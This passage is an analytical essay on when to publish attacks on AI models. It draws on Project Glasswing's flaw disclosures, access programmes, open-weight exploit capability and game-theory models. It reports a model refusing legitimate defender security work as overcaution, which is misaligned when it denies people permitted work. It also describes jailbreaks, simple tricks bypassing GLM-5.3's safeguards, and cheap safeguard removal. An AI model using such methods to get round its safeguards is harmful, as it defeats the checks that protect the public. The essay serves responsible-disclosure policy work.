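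Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger for publicity, and the model is now a standard example of a false alarm because anyone can run far stronger text generators at home. That judgment is a little harsh, since the nine-month delay only slightly hindered other researchers, and OpenAI could only guess what people would do with a model that wrote a few convincing paragraphs. Anthropic had better evidence in 2026 because its model had already written working exploits.

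### From April to August 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the first partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted defenders to fix what they could in the meantime. Anthropic had already used the model to find flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

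At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reports that they had asked for this, partly because they feared attackers would target them. In May Anthropic began letting them tell regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public, if they followed the usual disclosure practices. Representative Josh Gottheimer had argued in a letter to the company that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about an urgent risk. He was right, since a programme meant to help defenders had little reason to stop them from warning each other.

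On 2 June Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic wrote at the time that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it announced the general release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class.

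The two announcements conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic had said that safeguards needed to be strong and precise, but it seems to have given up precision in Fable 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as blocking "dual-use cyber work", which includes a good deal of defenders' daily work.

The same August announcement added a way to share a model's results without sharing the model. A company can have Mythos 5 scan its code and gets back a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The company's staff never write prompts for the model, so they can't ask it for an exploit.

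### How large was the jump?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute ranks the jump among the largest it has seen since it began testing. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, in the same group, so Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was short.

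Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he and Epoch AI are right about flaw-finding, the restriction was better targeted than it seemed. It mainly withheld the ability to write exploits, which attackers need most, while defenders outside the programme could still look for flaws with cheaper models, as *HoF-Bench* did.

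Success rates for exploits depend heavily on the task. Anthropic said Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit at the first attempt for more than 83% of the flaws in its internal tests. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to build a complete exploit for a known bug in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts (14%).

### Proving that a finding exists

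Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws but couldn't describe most of them without helping attackers. Schneier complained in June that the company was asking people to trust it. The public ledger that Anthropic had launched in May partly addresses this complaint by using a cryptographic hash.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to write a second file that gives the same string.

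For each finding, Anthropic (2026) writes a file with the project's name, the location of the flaw, a description and the steps to reproduce it. At first it publishes only a hash of the file. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the earlier hash. If the two match, Anthropic must have had exactly that text when it posted the hash.

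The file has to be long for this to be safe. Nobody could guess several paragraphs of technical description, but if the file held only a project's name, an attacker could hash the name of every well-known project until one matched.

The ledger also reveals less than Project Zero's early notices, which name the vendor and the product. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer, readers see only a hash and a date. After that they also see the severity, but not which program has the flaw. This looks like a sensible precaution after the cohttp case.

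A matching hash proves only that Anthropic had written the flaw down, not that the flaw is real. The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash, so to date the record, an outsider can rely only on the day someone first saw the hash online. But Anthropic never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding, so it can't post thousands of guesses and quietly delete the bad ones.

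### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

The counts of reported and fixed flaws are the best public measure of whether defenders used their head start. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of the flaws, or 12%, had been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Patrick Garrity, 2026) counts 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, or 0.6%.

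The table's figures for earlier dates come from the dashboard text that Lang posted in May, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), and his September follow-up, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| Count | Late May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
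| Fixed, on Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The 12% and 0.6% figures differ mostly because they use different denominators. The 37,966 are possible flaws that a model has suggested, and outside security firms have checked only 6,376 of them. Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them, so the 5,087 reports are the fairer denominator. Garrity's denominator measures the size of the backlog, which also matters. In June, he estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through it.

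*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the two counts of fixes differ because they measure different things. The 629 are all reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix. The 217 are the ledger entries that Anthropic has marked "fixed".

Anthropic hasn't explained why the other 412 lack that mark. It may add the mark only when it publishes the details, which it has usually done so far 45 days after a fix. That could explain the recent fixes but not all of them. The 421 fixes on the dashboard in early September were all more than 45 days old by 2 November, so at least 204 entries were either out of date or subject to a longer delay. The figure of 629 is probably closer to the truth, but outsiders can check much less of it.

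Even 12% is low for a programme meant to get flaws fixed early. This is partly because more than half of the reports went out after early September, so maintainers had had them for less than two months. Neither count includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, and these could be a large share of the benefit.

Garrity also notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 publicly numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low count doesn't show that, because it could also mean that flaws were fixed before attackers found them. The rate, about 4.5 per thousand, is also more than twice the rough rate for all flaws in 2026, though two cases are too few to show a real difference. Cornelißen mentions that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain the tone but doesn't make the counts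 wrong.

Garrity's criticism of the reports themselves is stronger. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings are real.

Both can be true, because the 94.2% covers only findings that an outside firm had reviewed. It also counts duplicates and bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic admits in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it doesn't have enough people to check what its models find. Severity ratings need checking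 as well. Among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had assessed as of September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

### Looser safeguards for verified researchers

A model that refuses all risky security work also refuses people who are paid to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run programmes that relax the safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic reorganised its programme into three levels on 6 October 2026 (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

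| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, at present longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

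An individual applying for Defense Access has to show a government photo ID and describe the work. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs recognised evidence that it does testing professionally, such as an accreditation or public credit for a recent find. A small firm without such evidence can offer a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

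Checking identity doesn't reveal someone's intentions, and a thief can steal a verified account. Anthropic therefore normally logs participants' activity to look for misuse, and it requires multi-factor login and access keys that expire within a week. Some uses stay forbidden at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is older. At first, it offered an invitation-only level for researchers who needed a more permissive model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company added levels in April that give users more capability as they pass more checks, and that users at the top level get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI says it gave a later model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, first to people who defend critical infrastructure.

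OpenAI says it wants to use objective criteria, including strong identity checks, to decide who gets access, and to reach legitimate defenders of every size (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). In April this approach differed clearly from Anthropic's, which was to pick organisations itself. Since October the two programmes have looked much more alike.

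### Who gets left out

The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes the main complaint from the spring, that 40 to 50 organisations saw what Mythos could find before everyone else did. Looser sharing rules helped outsiders hear about particular flaws, but didn't let a regional hospital or a small software company use the model to look for flaws in its own systems. Most of the first partners were also large firms that already had good security teams. However, their software runs on many other people's machines, which is a fair reason to start with them.

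There is also a commercial problem. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which security firms can compete, since access to models has become an advantage alongside talent and data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, so a firm that builds its business on the programme takes a risk it can do little about.

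The criteria favour applicants backed by institutions. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but not permission to develop exploits, however good their record. In an earlier October version of its rules, Anthropic also said that it weighs an applicant's legal environment, including the chance that someone could compel them to hand over access, and is more cautious with those who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they mean that a skilled researcher can be turned down because of the country they live in.

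Both programmes are for computer security, so someone who studies jailbreaks may still lose an account halfway through a project.

### Open-weight models

In the cohttp case, Claude Fable refused the task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, did it. The refusal delayed an honest expert and would have delayed an attacker about as long. AISI's tests suggest that DeepSeek's model was no better at narrow security tasks than a Claude model released five months earlier. Restricting the newest agents therefore can't prevent attacks that older and freely available ones can already carry out.

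A restriction can delay the attacks that only the newest models are capable of. How long depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that two open-weight models released in 2026 matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, got a similar result for one of the two, GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai released it in June, and it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

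AISI warned that its figures couldn't predict how soon an open-weight model would match the larger jump that Mythos Preview had made. It took about five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and at first gave it only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By early September anyone could download it.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main results. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

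Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and Vonk estimates that removing those safeguards costs about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if releasing open models looks reckless, so outside evidence is useful. Heldt and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 was almost as good as Anthropic's Opus 5 at attacking unpublished flaws, and Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for this kind of work.

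Five months is roughly long enough for one round of fixes, since vendors typically took three to four months to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative. But maintainers need the reports at the start of that period, and Anthropic had sent only 1,596 by late May. When GLM-5.3 became available for download, maintainers had fixed about 400 of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

A month later, the feared wave of attacks had not visibly arrived. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model by 6 October. This is a fair point against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time. People who run a model on their own machines also leave no records with its maker, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

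Restricting the strongest agents would achieve much less for published jailbreaks than it does for software flaws. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the open-weight Kimi-K2.5 could already do much of the work of turning a paper into running code, and stronger open-weight models have come out since. Any delay from restricting agents also helps only if somebody uses it to fix the weakness, and many jailbreaks have no complete fix.

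## Where the cases agree and differ, and what that means for each norm

Norms from virology and software security relied on conditions that attack research on AI often lacks. The table compares the seven cases on six of these conditions. The entries on rediscovery and worst harm are mostly judgements because few people have measured either.

| Case | Work needed to use a description | Fix, and how fast it spreads | Chance that others find it | Who needs the details to defend | Worst plausible harm | Who can enforce a rule |
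|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Foundry | About half an hour for an agent | Partial; quick on hosted models, never reaches old downloaded copies | Probably high for familiar kinds of jailbreak | Model companies and testers | Real help with a weapon | Nobody at present |
| Current AI practice | Little for text jailbreaks, more for attacks that need training | Often partial | Unknown | Model companies and firms that build on their models | Real help with a weapon | Conferences, which mostly ask for explanations |
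| H5N1 papers | A laboratory and skilled virologists | Vaccines and drugs, over months | Moderate among specialists (two teams succeeded at about the same time) | Surveillance laboratories in many countries | A pandemic | Journals and the Dutch government |
| US dual-use rules | Usually a laboratory and trained staff | Depends on the pathogen | Varies | Health agencies and vaccine developers | A pandemic | Funding agencies |
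| cohttp | A rough hint and an agent | Complete; a release in a week or two, then users must install it | High once developers discuss the fix in public | A few maintainers | Break-ins at sites that use the library | The project's maintainers |
| Project Zero | Perhaps hours, starting from a released fix | Usually complete; often three to four months, then weeks to install | Once about 1.4% in 90 days, now probably much higher | The vendor and companies that ship its code | Break-ins on a very large scale | Project Zero, through its deadline |
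| Claude Mythos | Little for anyone with a strong enough agent | Usually complete; maintainers had fixed 12% of reported flaws by November | High for web software, lower for subtle flaws in systems code | Maintainers of 680 projects | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Anthropic, until others have similar models |

The biology cases differ from the others because using a description takes a laboratory and years of training, so they are a poor precedent for publishing text jailbreaks in full.

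Software flaws usually have a fix that removes the problem, so Project Zero can use a deadline to make vendors finish it. Jailbreaks lack such a fix, so a deadline can only make a company improve its filter sooner.

Withholding details is more practical for jailbreaks of hosted models than it was for the H5N1 papers, because fewer people need them. Redacting the H5N1 papers failed partly because laboratories all over the world needed the missing parts. Only the company that runs a hosted model can retrain it, so a researcher can reach most of the people able to act with a handful of emails. This is much harder for open-weight models, because anybody may be running one.

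Most of the other cases also have an organization that can enforce a rule, such as a funding agency or Project Zero, but AI attack research has none with comparable power.

The cases agree most closely on timing. In each, much of the information was already out before people thought about who might use it. The NSABB reviewed the H5N1 work after Fouchier had announced it, cohttp's developers discussed their fix before users could install it, and jailbreak researchers often first face a question about misuse when they fill out a conference form.

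### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to compare fields like these. They consider both attackers' ability to use a paper and whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from one another.

The same considerations apply to defenders, along with three others: how many more people will look for a solution once they know about the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Publishing nuclear engineering research does little for defenders by any of these measures. For example, a uranium centrifuge design helps a country build bombs but doesn't help its neighbour protect itself from them.

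Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded in 2020 that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They were thinking mainly of AI that imitates people. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to pose as a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop employees from trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection helps only partly, because attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe also expected large technology companies to be the defenders most likely to make such discoveries on their own, so those companies would gain less from publication.

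A jailbreak falls somewhere between a software flaw and a faked voice. The company hosting a model can change it for all users at once, which favours publication, but the weakness may be built into the way the model works, and that does not favour publication.

The "Goldilocks zone" of people whom publication helps now includes more people with very little skill, because agents can write the code they used to need from somebody else. It also loses some skilled people, because agents can find some attacks without any paper. Whether the zone grows or shrinks overall depends on the attack.

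*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) later applied the framework to the release of whole models. It found that open release favours attackers more for AI than for ordinary software, but called this finding tentative because so many factors affect the balance.

### Giving defenders a head start

Two papers from July 2026 express parts of this argument mathematically. Both are about releasing AI models, so their results apply to attack papers only by analogy.

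In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that coordinated disclosure worked when attackers didn't already know about the flaw, vendors fixed it before anyone rediscovered it, and working backwards from the fix took long enough for users to update. Because agents weaken all three conditions, Landolt and colleagues ask whether early access to the newest model can give defenders a head start instead.

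It treats the question as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. An AI company chooses how long to keep a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then race over one to three software flaws, in rounds that stand for weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine more weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the fix once it is out. Each player's chance of completing a step in a given round depends on its AI model.

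The paper's main result is that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, but hardly benefit when both sides improve together. This follows from the average number of rounds each side needs, which is 1/p for a step that succeeds with probability p in each round. With Mythos Preview, the paper puts the attacker's chances at 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1, rounds on average. The same calculation for other players and models gives the rest of the table. The calculation covers a single flaw and leaves out the attacker's option of working from the fix.

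| Who has which model | Rounds until the attacker has an exploit | Rounds until the defender ships a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Better models speed up both sides, but on these estimates they give the attacker an advantage, which early access for defenders can offset. In the full game, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 when both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. The company's best choice was to give defenders the model 24 rounds (about 168 days) early, which brought the frequency back down to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates at random, some period of early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws for each new model.

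The case for a head start is more convincing than the figure of 168 days. The best head start falls to 12 rounds when the game has one flaw instead of two. The loss from delaying a release is assumed, because no public data exist. The success rates are estimates that GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while playing a panel of five security experts. For every model, it rated writing a fix as at least as easy as writing an exploit, but Heldt and colleagues found that agents' repairs scored zero in two of their five test environments.

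The game makes the defender look too strong by letting the defender see the attacker's progress and by assuming that every fix works. It also exaggerates the danger by assuming that the attacker cares only about damage, not cost. The lack of rival developers in the game matters more in practice. An open-weight model about as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits was available to everyone a few weeks before the 168 days would have ended.

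The analogy supports telling defenders about an attack before publishing the paper. But the defender does well in the game because users eventually install a complete fix, and many jailbreaks don't have one.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a restriction delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. An intelligence agency can steal a model or use a foreign one, while a volunteer maintainer often can't. Commey's formula for what release adds to a group's abilities by time t is

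q[1 − a(t)]

where q is how useful the model is to the group and a(t) is the chance that the group would have had an equivalent by then. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed values, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.39q to the attackers' abilities at the one-year mark and 0.50q to the defenders'. Opportunists with no other route gain almost the whole of q.

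Head starts can also give defenders less protection than they appear to. If defenders take two years on average to put a model to use and attackers find a substitute in three months, a year of exclusive access has only an 11% chance of protecting anyone in time.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with removable safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, and permanent controlled access in 18.3%. These shares aren't probabilities, and the share for controlled access varied from 7.7% to 32.3% depending on how wide a range of assumptions Commey allowed. It was also much higher where opportunistic misuse was severe. The result applies poorly to jailbreaks, because a maintainer can use a strong model to check any program but can do very little with a jailbreak of somebody else's chatbot.

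### A simple model of added harm

A formula of the same form illustrates how agents affect the decision to publish an attack, but all its values are assumed.

Let u be the chance that a reader who wants to misuse the attack can make it work, and r the chance that attackers would get it without the paper. The chance of a working attack is u if the author publishes and ur if not, assuming that attackers who get it another way are equally likely to make it work. Publication therefore adds u − ur, or u(1 − r), to the chance of a working attack.

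| Situation | u | r | Chance without the paper (ur) | Added by the paper, u(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| Agents can rebuild the attack but not find it | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.855 |
| Agents can do both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

If agents only make papers easier to use, publication adds nine times as much harm as before. If they also make rediscovery likely, it adds about twice as much as before. With u at 0.9, r would have to reach about 0.89 for publication to add as little harm as it did at the start. Attackers may still be likely to succeed when the figure in the last column is low. In the bottom row, they have a 72% chance of a working attack even if the author says nothing.

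The value of r varies widely among attackers. Suppose one attacker in ten is sophisticated, with an r of 0.8, and the other nine are casual, with an r of 0.05. If u is 0.9 for all of them, publication adds 0.79 on average, close to the worst row of the table. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise warn against judging a paper by the most capable actors alone. They would also exclude other researchers' future papers from r.

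The model leaves out when an attack would be rediscovered. Two attacks may have the same r over two years even if one would be rediscovered next week and the other next year, but publishing the second gives attackers many more months to use it.

It also leaves out the size of the harm. An attack with an added chance of 0.18 that helps someone make a pathogen is far worse to publish than one at 0.855 that makes a chatbot swear.

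The largest omission from u(1 − r) is the benefit to defenders. They also have some chance of being able to use the paper and some chance of learning about the attack without it, and agents raise both. Publishing may be worth a high u(1 − r) when a vendor will fix the flaw in a week, but may not be worth even a low one when the paper describes a jailbreak that nobody can do anything about.

### One jailbreak, six choices

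Suppose a team finds a text jailbreak that works on four companies' hosted models and gets some answers that would help with serious crimes. Each company can block some versions of the jailbreak with a filter or more training, but nobody knows how to remove the weakness.

Publishing everything at once mainly protects against neglect, because it puts all four companies under pressure. It also lets small firms that build on their models test for the weakness the same day. But anyone can use the attack before any filter is in place. The Project Zero case counts against this choice, because the threat of publication doesn't help when nobody knows how to fix the weakness. Full release is easier to defend when the attack is already circulating. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which analyses a jailbreak whose creator openly takes credit for it, argues that jailbreaks spread freely among enthusiasts while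 few people outside those communities study them.

Leaving out the code protects against people who have no agent or who give up easily. Fang and colleagues' agents built copies without the code that were less reliable but still worked. Such a copy is enough for an attacker, but it can mislead a defender. If the team publishes the full text, it should at least give the code to the companies.

The evidence for removing key details is better than the cohttp flaw suggests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on classifiers, the programs that screen requests to a model and the model's answers. The team left out the code, the attack strings and significant parts of the algorithm, then watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper. The engineers still had substantial research and development to do. Fang and colleagues'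 agents had a much easier task, probably because the papers they read had gaps by accident, while this team chose what to cut. But the test reflects the tools of early 2026, and the paper will still be online as agents improve.

The PHP flaws also suggest that details still matter. According to the account Willison reproduces, the few details in Calif's video sped up work on exploits, although a rumour was already circulating. For the team's jailbreak, removing details helps only if the missing part took a long search to find. If the trick is a way of phrasing a request, an agent can keep trying different wordings until one works on one of the four models. Removing details also prevents outsiders from checking the team's results.

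Delaying publication gives companies time to build partial defences. At least six weeks before publication, the *Boundary Point* team told the two companies whose systems it had tested, and both reproduced the attack and started work on mitigations. During the delay, users rely on safeguards that don't work, and somebody else may find the attack. The embargo needs a fixed end date, because otherwise the slowest of the four companies could extend it indefinitely. Project Zero's policy of publishing on a set date is a good precedent.

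Gated access keeps the working attack from casual attackers while letting testers use it. But somebody has to vet the readers, and researchers without an institution tend to be left out. The H5N1 papers showed how hard it is to set up such a system quickly for readers worldwide, but four companies and a few dozen testers are far fewer readers to vet. The Mythos case shows both the benefit and the unfairness. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported praise from Mozilla, Cloudflare, the UK government and others with early access, while open-source maintainers were flooded with reports.

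Access restrictions also have to cover what appears in the paper itself. *Voluntary Servitude* restricts its full set of attack texts but includes one example from each family, and an agent may need only one.

Publishing nothing is the only choice that gives later agents no text to work from, and it protects best against people who would never have thought of the attack. But others can still rediscover the attack, and customers and other researchers stay unaware of the weakness. The team can report the attack to the companies privately. It could also publish a hash of its write-up, as Anthropic does for software flaws, to prove later that it had the attack first. The US rules for dual-use research support this much caution only for work with severe consequences, and are meant to require it before the experiment begins. Silence would be reasonable for a jailbreak that gives real help with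 a pathogen, at least until the companies' defences hold up in tests, but excessive for one that produces insults.

For this jailbreak, the team would probably do best to combine several of these choices. It could tell the four companies and set a publication date about six weeks to three months away. On that date it would disclose that the weakness exists, publish the test results and any defence, and restrict the working material to the companies and a short list of testers.

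### The case for openness

The best argument for openness is that secrecy may now mostly delay defenders, since determined attackers have agents and open-weight models. Secrecy can also mislead, because a company that knows about an unpublished jailbreak could put off fixing it. Silvanovich similarly warned that delaying publication after a fix could give users false confidence.

Defenders can also use attacks directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that training a model on jailbreak prompts is a promising way to make it more robust. Openness also helps outsiders hold AI companies to account, a benefit that Shevlane and Dafoe recognise but leave out of their framework.

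The reply is that much of this depends on a high r, which nobody has measured for new jailbreaks. Researchers sometimes infer a high r from how easy an attack is to carry out, but that is evidence of a high u. For example, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which describes an attack disclosed to OpenAI before publication, argues that hiding the method would add little security because anyone who can write a prompt can carry it out. If an attack is easy to copy but hard to think of, publishing it adds more harm.

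Companies can also train on prompts that researchers send them privately. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a jailbreak collection that was shared with leading AI companies before release. Papers that release their material often do little else for defenders. Of the 27 papers on hacking agents that released code or prompts, Happe and Cito found only four that took specific countermeasures, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access or giving defenders advice about AI agents in particular. Four of the 27 papers that released neither also took such measures, so authors who withhold material don't seem to be more careful in other ways.

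### The case for restraint

Nobody can withdraw a paper once people have copied it. An author judges the danger by today's agents, but later readers will have better ones, so u keeps rising after the decision to publish. If the weakness has no fix, the benefit to defenders may never match u.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge a whole line of work, not just the current paper. Some people dismissed the risk from GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but later research soon began to remove that limitation. Happe and colleagues expect AI agents to favour attackers in the short term. They argue that if a hacking tool lowers the barrier to misuse much more than it helps defence, its makers should keep it private, even though this goes against hackers' tradition of full disclosure.

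This argument is stronger for a pathogen than for a jailbreak of a hosted model. Companies retire models, and the attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt worked much less often on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-4o. Better agents also raise r, because next year an agent that can fill the gaps in a paper may be able to find the attack without the paper.

Restraint also definitely reduces checking and slows defence, while the harm it prevents is often uncertain. Even in software, attackers seem to use only a tiny share of published flaws. In AI, the decision about what stays secret would often fall to the company whose product the research embarrasses, which has an obvious interest in keeping it quiet.
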